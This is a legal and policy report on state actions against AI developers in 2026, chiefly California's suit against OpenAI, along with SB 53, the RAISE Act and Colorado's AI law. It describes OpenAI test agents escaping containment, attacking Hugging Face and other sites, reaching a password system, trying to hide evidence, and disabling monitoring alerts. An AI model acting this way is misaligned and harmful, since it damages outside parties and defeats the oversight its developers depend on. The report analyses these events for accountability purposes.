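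OpenAI also appointed a second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano has a background in AI safety. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also points to directors' outside interests, including Altman's personal stakes of more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI.

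Shortly before that appointment, Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 commitments:

| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The reviewers campaigned against the restructuring, so their doubts warrant some caution. But the eight "presumed" ratings show how little an outsider can check. One possible breach concerned resources. The reviewers found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and its safety committee consists of part-time directors.

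In May 2026, before the accident, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of labor, philanthropic and civic groups, urged Bonta to commission an independent valuation and check whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, wrote in July that his office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI, but they did not say what it was about.

The July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face then tested the safety commitments. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity by its agents in June, and they resumed the tests in July after the agents crashed a server. How to respond each time was a safety decision, so the mission should have been the only consideration. It is not publicly known whether anyone consulted the committee. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, which is useful but began only after the hack.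 The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but these agents escaped during internal testing. The committee also oversees safety practices during development and may be able to stop a dangerous test, depending on the terms of the unpublished contract.

Duball reported that Bonta opened an investigation in September. After subpoenaing OpenAI, Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes instead of charity law. It alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information. If so, the quarterly meetings were a poor substitute for evidence obtained by compulsion.

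Bonta had practical reasons to choose those laws. The unfair competition statute allows civil penalties, which the 2025 agreement does not, and a nuisance claim does not require him to prove what the directors were thinking. The agreement also left him free to sue on other grounds. But he may have given up a simpler argument if OpenAI's records show that commercial pressure kept the tests going.

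Delaware has served its own investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Delaware's influence over OpenAI comes mainly from its role as the nonprofit's home state, so Jennings may be the more likely of the two attorneys general to rely on the commitments. Neither state is publicly known to have sued over a breach of them.

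### Developers that were never charities

The states obtained these promises because OpenAI held charitable assets and wanted a restructuring that they could challenge. The states don't have this leverage over its main rivals. Aguilar and Bracy note that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic compete with OpenAI without a charity controlling their boards.

A rival could adopt a similar public mission by becoming a public benefit corporation, but that would not give the states the same power. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the directors fail to balance the public benefit against profits. Attorneys general supervise charities but have no such role for these companies. If shareholders are content with a risky release, there may be nobody with both the right and the desire to object.

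The states had the most influence over OpenAI before they agreed to its restructuring. They could regain some of it as the company prepares to go public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. Investors will want to know whether the nonprofit's control is secure, so OpenAI has a reason to settle any dispute about that control before the sale. OpenAI would also have to notify the states if the sale involved weakening the nonprofit's rights.

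Attorneys general could ask other developers for the same terms, such as a safety committee that can stop a release and report to the state. In exchange, they would most likely have to offer to settle a lawsuit, so they would first need evidence that the developer had broken the law. A legislature could instead require such committees at all frontier developers, including those that were never charities.

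## California v. OpenAI: a state sues over the loss of control of AI agents

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its AI agents had carried out during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appears to be the first by a state over the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The suit is the best test so far of whether a state can police the safety of frontier AI, because the danger to outsiders came from inside a research laboratory. Bonta filed it less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. He based the case on two broad and much older laws rather than on the statute California had passed for frontier developers a year earlier.

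### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, call it the first law in the country to regulate the developers of frontier models. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must:

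- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks of its internal use of models, normally every three months;
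- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether it is following its framework.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a large developer can make its framework as strict or as loose as it likes, but once the framework is published, breaking it violates state law. Incident reports go to the emergency office, which may pass them to other agencies, but the attorney general does not automatically receive them. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

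Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. For a developer with annual revenue just above the law's $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty would be about 18 hours of revenue. That will not deter a company that stands to gain a lot from releasing a model a month earlier. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules might deter it more.

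New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, resembles SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Recipient of reports | California Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
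| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |

### The Midas Project's complaint

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53. The Midas Project argued that this rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model acting against the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

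OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own over long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and staff judgment. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project had the better reading if the framework's text tied the safeguards to the rating alone. But a judge might hesitate to penalize a company for an honest misreading of its own document. OpenAI could also rewrite the document before the next release, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. To enforce a promise in a framework, a state therefore has to show what the promise meant when the developer allegedly broke it.

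### The July 2026 attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a research environment that should have kept them off the public internet. Agents running on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives the main figures from the state's complaint: about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board, around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, and they took roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. According to Bot Mutiny, the agents also tried to hide evidence of what they had done.

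OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. On July 21, it disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Other incidents then came to light, and *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several from the complaint. Agents got into RubyGems, a library of shared software, and took data from Australian government websites. The state also cites incidents involving a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees'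 names, birth dates and addresses.

The Hugging Face attack may not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, even though it is the best-known case of a developer losing control of its agents. Under the law, a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury, and no one is known to have been hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but that means an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The last category, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, fits better, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

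OpenAI could reasonably dispute each of those conditions. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until early August to report it to the emergency office. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it filed one.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He served an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later.

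That was very fast compared with earlier cases. The states investigating Meta took almost two years to file. A public interest law nonprofit was even faster, suing OpenAI in California in late September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bot Mutiny reports that the nonprofit's suit relies on California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hacking laws usually depend on what the intruder knew, which is hard to judge when the intruder is software, whereas Bonta's claims are about what OpenAI knew.

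Because California Attorney General Bonta sued quickly, he had to draft his allegations without most of OpenAI's internal records. He says he had received little beyond public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena before suing. By suing first, he gained the right to demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath as part of the case.

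He did get one important admission from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count could include anything from a brief connection to an unapproved website to an attack on another company. OpenAI says most of the cases it has identified were of low severity, with little or no impact. The state cannot independently check that until it sees the records of each case.

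### Two old laws and one new one

The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law, which is California's UDAP law, and the Civil Code section that lets public officers stop a public nuisance. It does not list SB 53. The state also seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, of up to $2,500 per violation, instead of SB 53's $1 million.

SB 53 could still support the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff can prove a practice unlawful by showing that it broke another law. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. A large developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53, so the alleged failure, if proven, could count as an unlawful practice.

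SB 53 is a poor choice for the main claim. It provides for penalties but not expressly for an injunction, and Bonta wants to change how OpenAI tests its models. Its definitions depend on mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. OpenAI answered the Midas Project's complaint by citing an ambiguity in its framework, and it might cite another. Relying on a statute about AI would also invite the argument that federal policy should override that statute, whereas the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law apply to every business in the state.

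In its first year, SB 53 has been most useful to the attorney general as a source of written promises. The law required OpenAI to publish a framework, which then became a standard for judging what happened in July.

### What the state has to prove

The suit makes four different arguments about the same events:

| Argument | What the state must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements about its testing were likely to mislead the public | Some statements may be too vague to be false |
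| Unfair practice | The harm from the testing outweighs the reasons for it, or the testing offends a policy set by law | Courts disagree on which test to apply |
| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke another law | The state has to prove that violation too |
| Public nuisance | The testing substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right of the public | Few people have yet suffered visible harm |

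The fraud argument is probably the strongest. The state does not have to prove intent to deceive or, as in Arizona's case, that any customer relied on what OpenAI said. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI used the words "constant oversight" or something close to them, it will have trouble defending them, because it learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim, days afterward. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

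OpenAI may answer that its statements were general descriptions of its safety work, which courts often treat as harmless boasting. That defense would work for a promise to "take safety seriously", but not for a specific account of how OpenAI monitored and isolated its agents. The state would have to compare specific statements with what engineers were doing at the time, and most of that evidence is in OpenAI's logs and internal messages.

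If California won only on fraud, the victory would have limited value for safety, because OpenAI could comply with an order against misleading statements by describing its testing more modestly, without making the testing any safer. The unfairness and nuisance arguments are harder to prove, but they concern the tests themselves and would apply even if OpenAI had told the public nothing.

A judge deciding whether the practice was unfair would probably ask how the research benefited from the way OpenAI ran it. Developers have good reasons to test models with some safeguards removed, because doing so shows them what a model can do. In its complaint, the state accepts that OpenAI puts protections in its public models, but objects that OpenAI left them out in an environment that could not contain the agents. The state's case will be much stronger if it can show that an easy precaution, such as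 stopping the tests at the first sign of an escape, would have prevented the attack.

### Treating a research laboratory as a nuisance

California law defines a nuisance broadly, and the definition includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The classic examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads. States and cities have since brought public nuisance claims against the makers of tobacco, lead paint, guns and opioids, with mixed results.

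California's most important precedent is the lead paint case that ten cities and counties won against three paint companies. In 2017 an appeals court upheld most of a judgment making the companies pay to remove old paint from homes. The companies had sold a legal product, but had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. That may be why Bonta accuses OpenAI in his complaint of "knowingly" developing its models without adequate safeguards. The paint case also shows how long such suits can take. It began in 2000, and the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million.

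Other courts have been wary. In 2021 a judge in Orange County, California, rejected a nuisance claim by local governments against opioid makers, and Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson in a similar case. A common objection is that a manufacturer has no control over a product after selling it.

Florida will have to answer that objection in its suit against OpenAI. In its June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asks a court to end the "dangerous public nuisance" it says ChatGPT has become. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls this an unusual approach that could set a precedent for regulating chatbots. But ChatGPT's effects depend on what millions of people type into it, and many of them find it useful.

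California's claim is closer to the polluted river example. OpenAI had sold nothing to Hugging Face. It was running the agents on its own computers, could have shut them down, and let the damage spread to others on the internet. Breaking into a server is not speech, so the First Amendment problem that complicates the chatbot cases hardly arises.

The weak point in the state's case is the number of people affected. Hugging Face, RubyGems and a few dozen other organizations have a real grievance, but each could sue for itself, and a court might see a series of private wrongs instead of one public one. The state argues that the whole public bears the risk, and Bonta has said that AI agents could break into the power grid, hospitals and banks. Judges can stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs, but they usually want proof that serious harm is likely and not merely possible. More than 80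 losses of control in testing are decent evidence that escapes will continue, but much weaker evidence that one of them will black out a city.

OpenAI can also argue that the nuisance is over because it has changed its testing since July. The state can respond by citing OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that in early October the company said agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI deserves credit for these disclosures, but they make it harder for the company to claim that it has solved the problem.

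### Counting violations

The suit names two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each for every violation, or $5,000 in all. The total depends almost entirely on how the judge counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control in testing | 80 | $400,000 |
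| A hostile action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A California customer who saw a misleading statement (hypothetical) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The third method is plausible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. In OpenAI's case, the judge would have to consider how serious and persistent the conduct was and what the company could afford, and would almost certainly award less than the maximum for a million customers. Even so, a consumer statute with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation. If all 80 incidents violated SB 53, the penalties would total at most $80 million, and most of the incidents probably would not qualify.

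The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because the July tests involved unreleased models that had earned nothing yet. The state is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face or the other organizations whose systems the agents entered.

### OpenAI says the suit singles it out

According to Boone, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major laboratories have found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. OpenAI also says it has been open with Bonta's office and will keep working with it on industry-wide standards.

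This is partly true. Bot Mutiny cites a BBC report that Anthropic, Meta and Google have said their models carried out similar attacks. If Bonta wins, OpenAI will have to follow court-ordered testing rules while its rivals do not, and, having disclosed the most, it will have given the state the most material to use against it. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. SB 53's reporting duties should make that less likely, but they cover only the most serious incidents.

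As a legal defense, though, the argument is weak. An attorney general can sue one company without suing every other that may have done the same, and a widespread danger can still be a nuisance. The deception claims depend on OpenAI's own statements. Industry practice matters most to the unfairness claims, since a judge might hesitate to condemn precautions that every competitor also considered adequate. Bonta could answer the complaint that suing only OpenAI is unfair by investigating the other developers. When he served the subpoena, his office said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

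The state and the company also disagree about what kind of event this was. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta's view that the law is the same for a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." OpenAI calls the incidents "misalignment", a scientific problem that nobody has fully solved. Both descriptions can be right. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a capable agent will follow instructions, which is a reason for stronger containment and closer monitoring, and these are ordinary engineering and management tasks.

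### What a judge could order

No judge had ruled on any part of the case by November 17, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI had not yet answered it in court. A trial could be years away, but California could ask for a preliminary injunction before then. If the law authorizes an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, state courts presume that refusing one would harm the public.

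An order telling OpenAI to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce. A judge would also be badly placed to write technical specifications for containing a model that does not exist yet. Terms about procedure would last longer. They might require OpenAI to:

1. monitor agents continuously during tests, with someone on duty who has the authority to stop them;
2. halt a test at the first sign of an escape, and record who decided to resume it and why;
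3. report every loss of control to the attorney general within a few days, whether or not it meets SB 53's definition;
4. pay for an independent auditor with access to the research environment.

Orders like these could make a difference. The second term addresses a decision that OpenAI's staff made when they resumed testing in July after noticing suspicious activity in June. Under the third, the state would have learned of most of the 80 incidents as they happened. An order from a court in San Francisco would also protect people everywhere that OpenAI's agents might reach, because its research environment is a single operation and the company can't contain its agents for Californians only. By contrast, Florida's teenagers may not benefit from the other states' deal with Meta.

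OpenAI has already promised some of this. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes its August plans to create more isolated test environments, restrict internet access, tighten control of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and use more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. The most likely good outcome of the suit is a consent decree that turns those plans into obligations, as Meta's settlement did with its Teen Accounts.

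OpenAI has also shown that it can stop work when it wants to. According to the complaint, it announced on September 25 that it was pausing training of its most capable models, then ended the pause on October 1, the day after Bonta's subpoena. The state had no say in either decision, but a court order could give it one, for example by requiring OpenAI to notify the state before resuming training after a serious incident.

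### Finding out afterward

California, like everyone else, found out late about the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI, which then told the public. A state that relies on such reports will miss any incident that the victim doesn't notice and the developer isn't looking for. California learned of the 80 losses of control only by investigating, months after some of them had occurred.

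SB 53's quarterly summaries were supposed to give the state some advance warning about models that developers use internally. But they contain the developer's own assessment of the risk, and OpenAI evidently did not expect its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a summary that accurately reported its assessment would have wrongly reassured the state. To get better warning, California would need staff who can read and question test results, whether in the emergency office or in the AI unit that Bonta is building.

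The state also has no power to approve a model before its release. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires disclosure instead. A developer can honestly report that its new model is dangerous, release it the same day, and still comply with the law. Bonta could then ask a judge to stop the release as a threatened nuisance, but he would have only hours or days to assemble proof from the developer's own report. The safety committee that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep can stop a release without going to court, but its members are OpenAI directors, and the other developers made no such promise to California.

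## Colorado's AI law: the federal government joins a suit against a state

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI, the developer of Grok, had brought against Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over a state law on discrimination by AI. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. Within five weeks of xAI's suit, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law and replaced it with a weaker one. No judge had ruled on whether the original law was constitutional.

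### What the 2024 law required

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that make or play a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about Colorado residents, such as whether they get a job, loan, apartment or medical care. Companies had to guard against algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, a company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

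xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the main duties:

- A developer had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, explain its precautions to customers and the public, and tell the attorney general if it received a credible report that its system had discriminated.
- A business using the system had to adopt a risk-management policy and carry out impact assessments.
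- People dealing with an AI system had to be told so.

Suppose a Denver hospital buys software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, and the software marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. If more women than men take such breaks to raise children, the software will rank women lower on average. Under the act, the hospital would have had to check for such patterns itself, and the developer would have had to report a credible complaint to Weiser. Massachusetts, by contrast, had to demand records from the student lender Earnest to examine a similar problem.

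Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. But in August 2025 Weiser called the act "really problematic" and said it needed to be fixed. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it. The legislature could not agree on a revision and instead postponed the start date to June 30, 2026.

### The claims against Colorado

xAI sued on April 9, and the DOJ moved to join on April 24. Their constitutional claims overlapped only on equal protection:

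| Claim | Who made it | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | xAI | Colorado would make Grok express the state's views and make xAI publish statements on a disputed subject |
| Reach beyond the state | xAI | The law regulates decisions made entirely elsewhere |
| Burden on interstate trade | xAI | The national cost clearly exceeds the local benefit |
| Vagueness | xAI | Terms such as "historical discrimination" have no clear meaning |
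| Equal protection | xAI and the DOJ | The law pushes companies to treat people differently by race or sex |

The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act unlawfully required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and unlawfully exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. The second objection was stronger, because the U.S. Supreme Court has become hostile to racial preferences that a government justifies as advancing diversity. But a judge could have struck down the exemption and left the rest of the act in place.

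If the first objection makes Colorado's disparate-impact rule unconstitutional, the federal rule may be unconstitutional too, since the Supreme Court has read federal employment law to forbid unjustified disparate impact since 1971. The DOJ's position is also in tension with xAI's complaint, in which the company argued that Colorado gained little from its act because federal civil rights laws already prohibited discriminatory outcomes in the same fields.

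The free speech claim has the widest implications for AI oversight. States can usually require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its products. xAI argued that this rule did not apply because researchers disagree about how to measure bias, citing papers listing dozens of competing measures. Colorado could reply that scoring a job application is a business decision, not an expression of opinion. That answer works well for the hospital's software, but less well for a general chatbot that people also ask about politics and history. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also depend on disclosure, and experts disagree about catastrophic risk at least as much as they do about bias.

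### The Dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the Dormant Commerce Clause.

xAI's best illustration was a traveling patient. A health care company with no offices in Colorado licenses Grok from xAI in California. A Colorado resident visits one of the company's clinics while away from home, and a doctor there uses Grok to make a medical decision. Colorado's act could apply to that decision because it protected residents wherever they were.

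xAI's main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected any automatic rule against state laws with effects outside the state. xAI acknowledged this in its complaint, but pointed to a footnote in the ruling that treats laws differently if they directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state.

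Colorado's best reply is that xAI does have a connection to the state. The act covered only developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI says it has many registered users there. Like the pork producers, it chose to sell in a state with stricter rules. xAI also stressed that no major AI developer has its headquarters in Colorado, but in the pork case it made no difference that producers were based out of state. As for the burden on interstate trade, xAI said it would have to change Grok nationwide. Colorado could answer that xAI might instead adapt only the version it sells for hiring or lending in the state, and that protecting residents from discrimination is a substantial local benefit.

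The patient example is harder to answer. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a Minnesota law that regulated precious-metal dealers' sales to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. That decision came before *Ross* and does not bind Colorado's federal courts, but it shows that a state law can fail in court when it applies to residents wherever they are. A legislature can avoid most of the problem by covering only decisions made in the state or about people who are there. The argument is therefore more likely to narrow state AI laws than to eliminate them.

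### Colorado agrees not to enforce

Three days after the DOJ moved to join, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between the parties. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from starting an investigation or enforcement action under the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same legislative session. xAI must request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The ban covers all violations up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

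The order's wording protects every company covered by the act, although xAI was the only company suing. Weiser gave up little at first. The act was not yet in force, and he had already told the court he would not enforce it until the session and any resulting rulemaking were over, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

The agreement has more serious consequences once the replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. If the rules became final on December 15, 2026, xAI would have until January 12 to file. If the judge then ruled on April 12, the state could act only on violations after April 26. The order rules out cases about earlier violations rather than postponing them, so a business could ignore the new act for almost four months and never face a case under it for violations in that time.

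The DOJ's role also makes the suit harder to end. The order lists the United States as a plaintiff-intervenor, a party with its own claim. If xAI dropped its claims or settled, the DOJ could try to continue, much as the states continued against Live Nation after the DOJ left that case.

### A narrower law replaces it

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). What remains is mostly a set of rights for individuals, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes:

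| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care required | No specific duty |
| Impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notice that AI is involved | Required | Required, though a prominent public notice can be enough |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation and a chance to correct data | Plain-language explanation and a chance to correct data |
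| Start date | Never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

A nurse rejected by the hospital would learn that software had played a part and could correct a wrong date in her work history. But the new act would not require anyone to check whether the penalty for career breaks disadvantages women. If Weiser's office found that it did, the office could still bring a case under ordinary discrimination law.

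The change had other causes besides the lawsuit. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the new act to several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses. CBS News (2026) reported that Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time. Goodwin lists the Trump administration's preemption efforts among the pressures that led to the rewrite.

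Still, the suit and the approaching start date probably hurried a retreat that many of the state's leaders already wanted. Legislators had failed to agree in two regular sessions and a special one. xAI noted in April that nobody had yet introduced a bill in the current session, but Polis signed one 35 days after the company sued.

xAI's challenge was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Weiser's office held a hearing that month on draft rules for the new act and said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise would not bind the office later, and asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations.

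The same draft rules cover a second 2026 statute, on chatbot safety. The court's order probably does not stop Colorado from enforcing this statute, because it does not replace the 2024 act.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

The DOJ's intervention was part of a campaign that President Trump started on December 11, 2025, with the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order presents American dominance in AI as a matter of national and economic security. Its supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would slow developers down and let the strictest state set the rules for the whole country.

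A president cannot override a state law by executive order alone. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order instructs federal officials, and it can displace state law only if it uses a power that Congress or the Constitution has given the president. Likewise, federal agencies' rules can preempt state law only within the authority Congress gave those agencies. Congress has not passed a general AI statute that would let the president or an agency set aside state AI laws.

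The order therefore works indirectly, in four main ways:

1. **Lawsuits.** It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the DOJ to challenge state laws. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.
2. **A list of targets.** The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The review was due in March 2026, but the department had not published it by that spring, according to Cooper and Weaver (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.
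3. **Money.** States with such laws could lose part of their funding from a $42 billion federal broadband program. They could challenge a cut by arguing that Congress never attached that condition to the money.
4. **A proposal to Congress.** Officials had to draft a law preempting state AI rules. Moore & Van Allen list the exceptions it had to preserve, which include child safety and a state's own purchases of AI.

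*AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (Rubin, Gass et al., 2025) predicted that the effort would face legal hurdles. One appeared in the Colorado case, where neither xAI nor the DOJ based its challenge on preemption, presumably because no federal AI statute conflicted with Colorado's law.

Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed it (ABC News (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). In July, the administration made another proposal aimed at state AI laws, citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

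### Minnesota keeps its law in force

A second xAI suit shows that a state can hold out against both xAI and the DOJ. After Grok users created nearly nude images of real people, Minnesota banned technology that generates such realistic intimate images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. The DOJ filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

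Attorney General Keith Ellison did not agree to wait. On September 4 the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI did not sue until almost three months after the ban passed. The judge also found that xAI faced no irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favored the state, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

The decision leaves the free speech question open, so Minnesota could still lose. But it can enforce the ban in the meantime (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). The difference from Colorado seems at least partly political. Minnesota was defending a narrow law against a harm the public had just seen, while Colorado's governor, attorney general and main sponsor had all criticized their state's act.

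### A federal ban would reach every state

Congress could block states from enforcing their AI laws, which the president cannot do. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defense bill.

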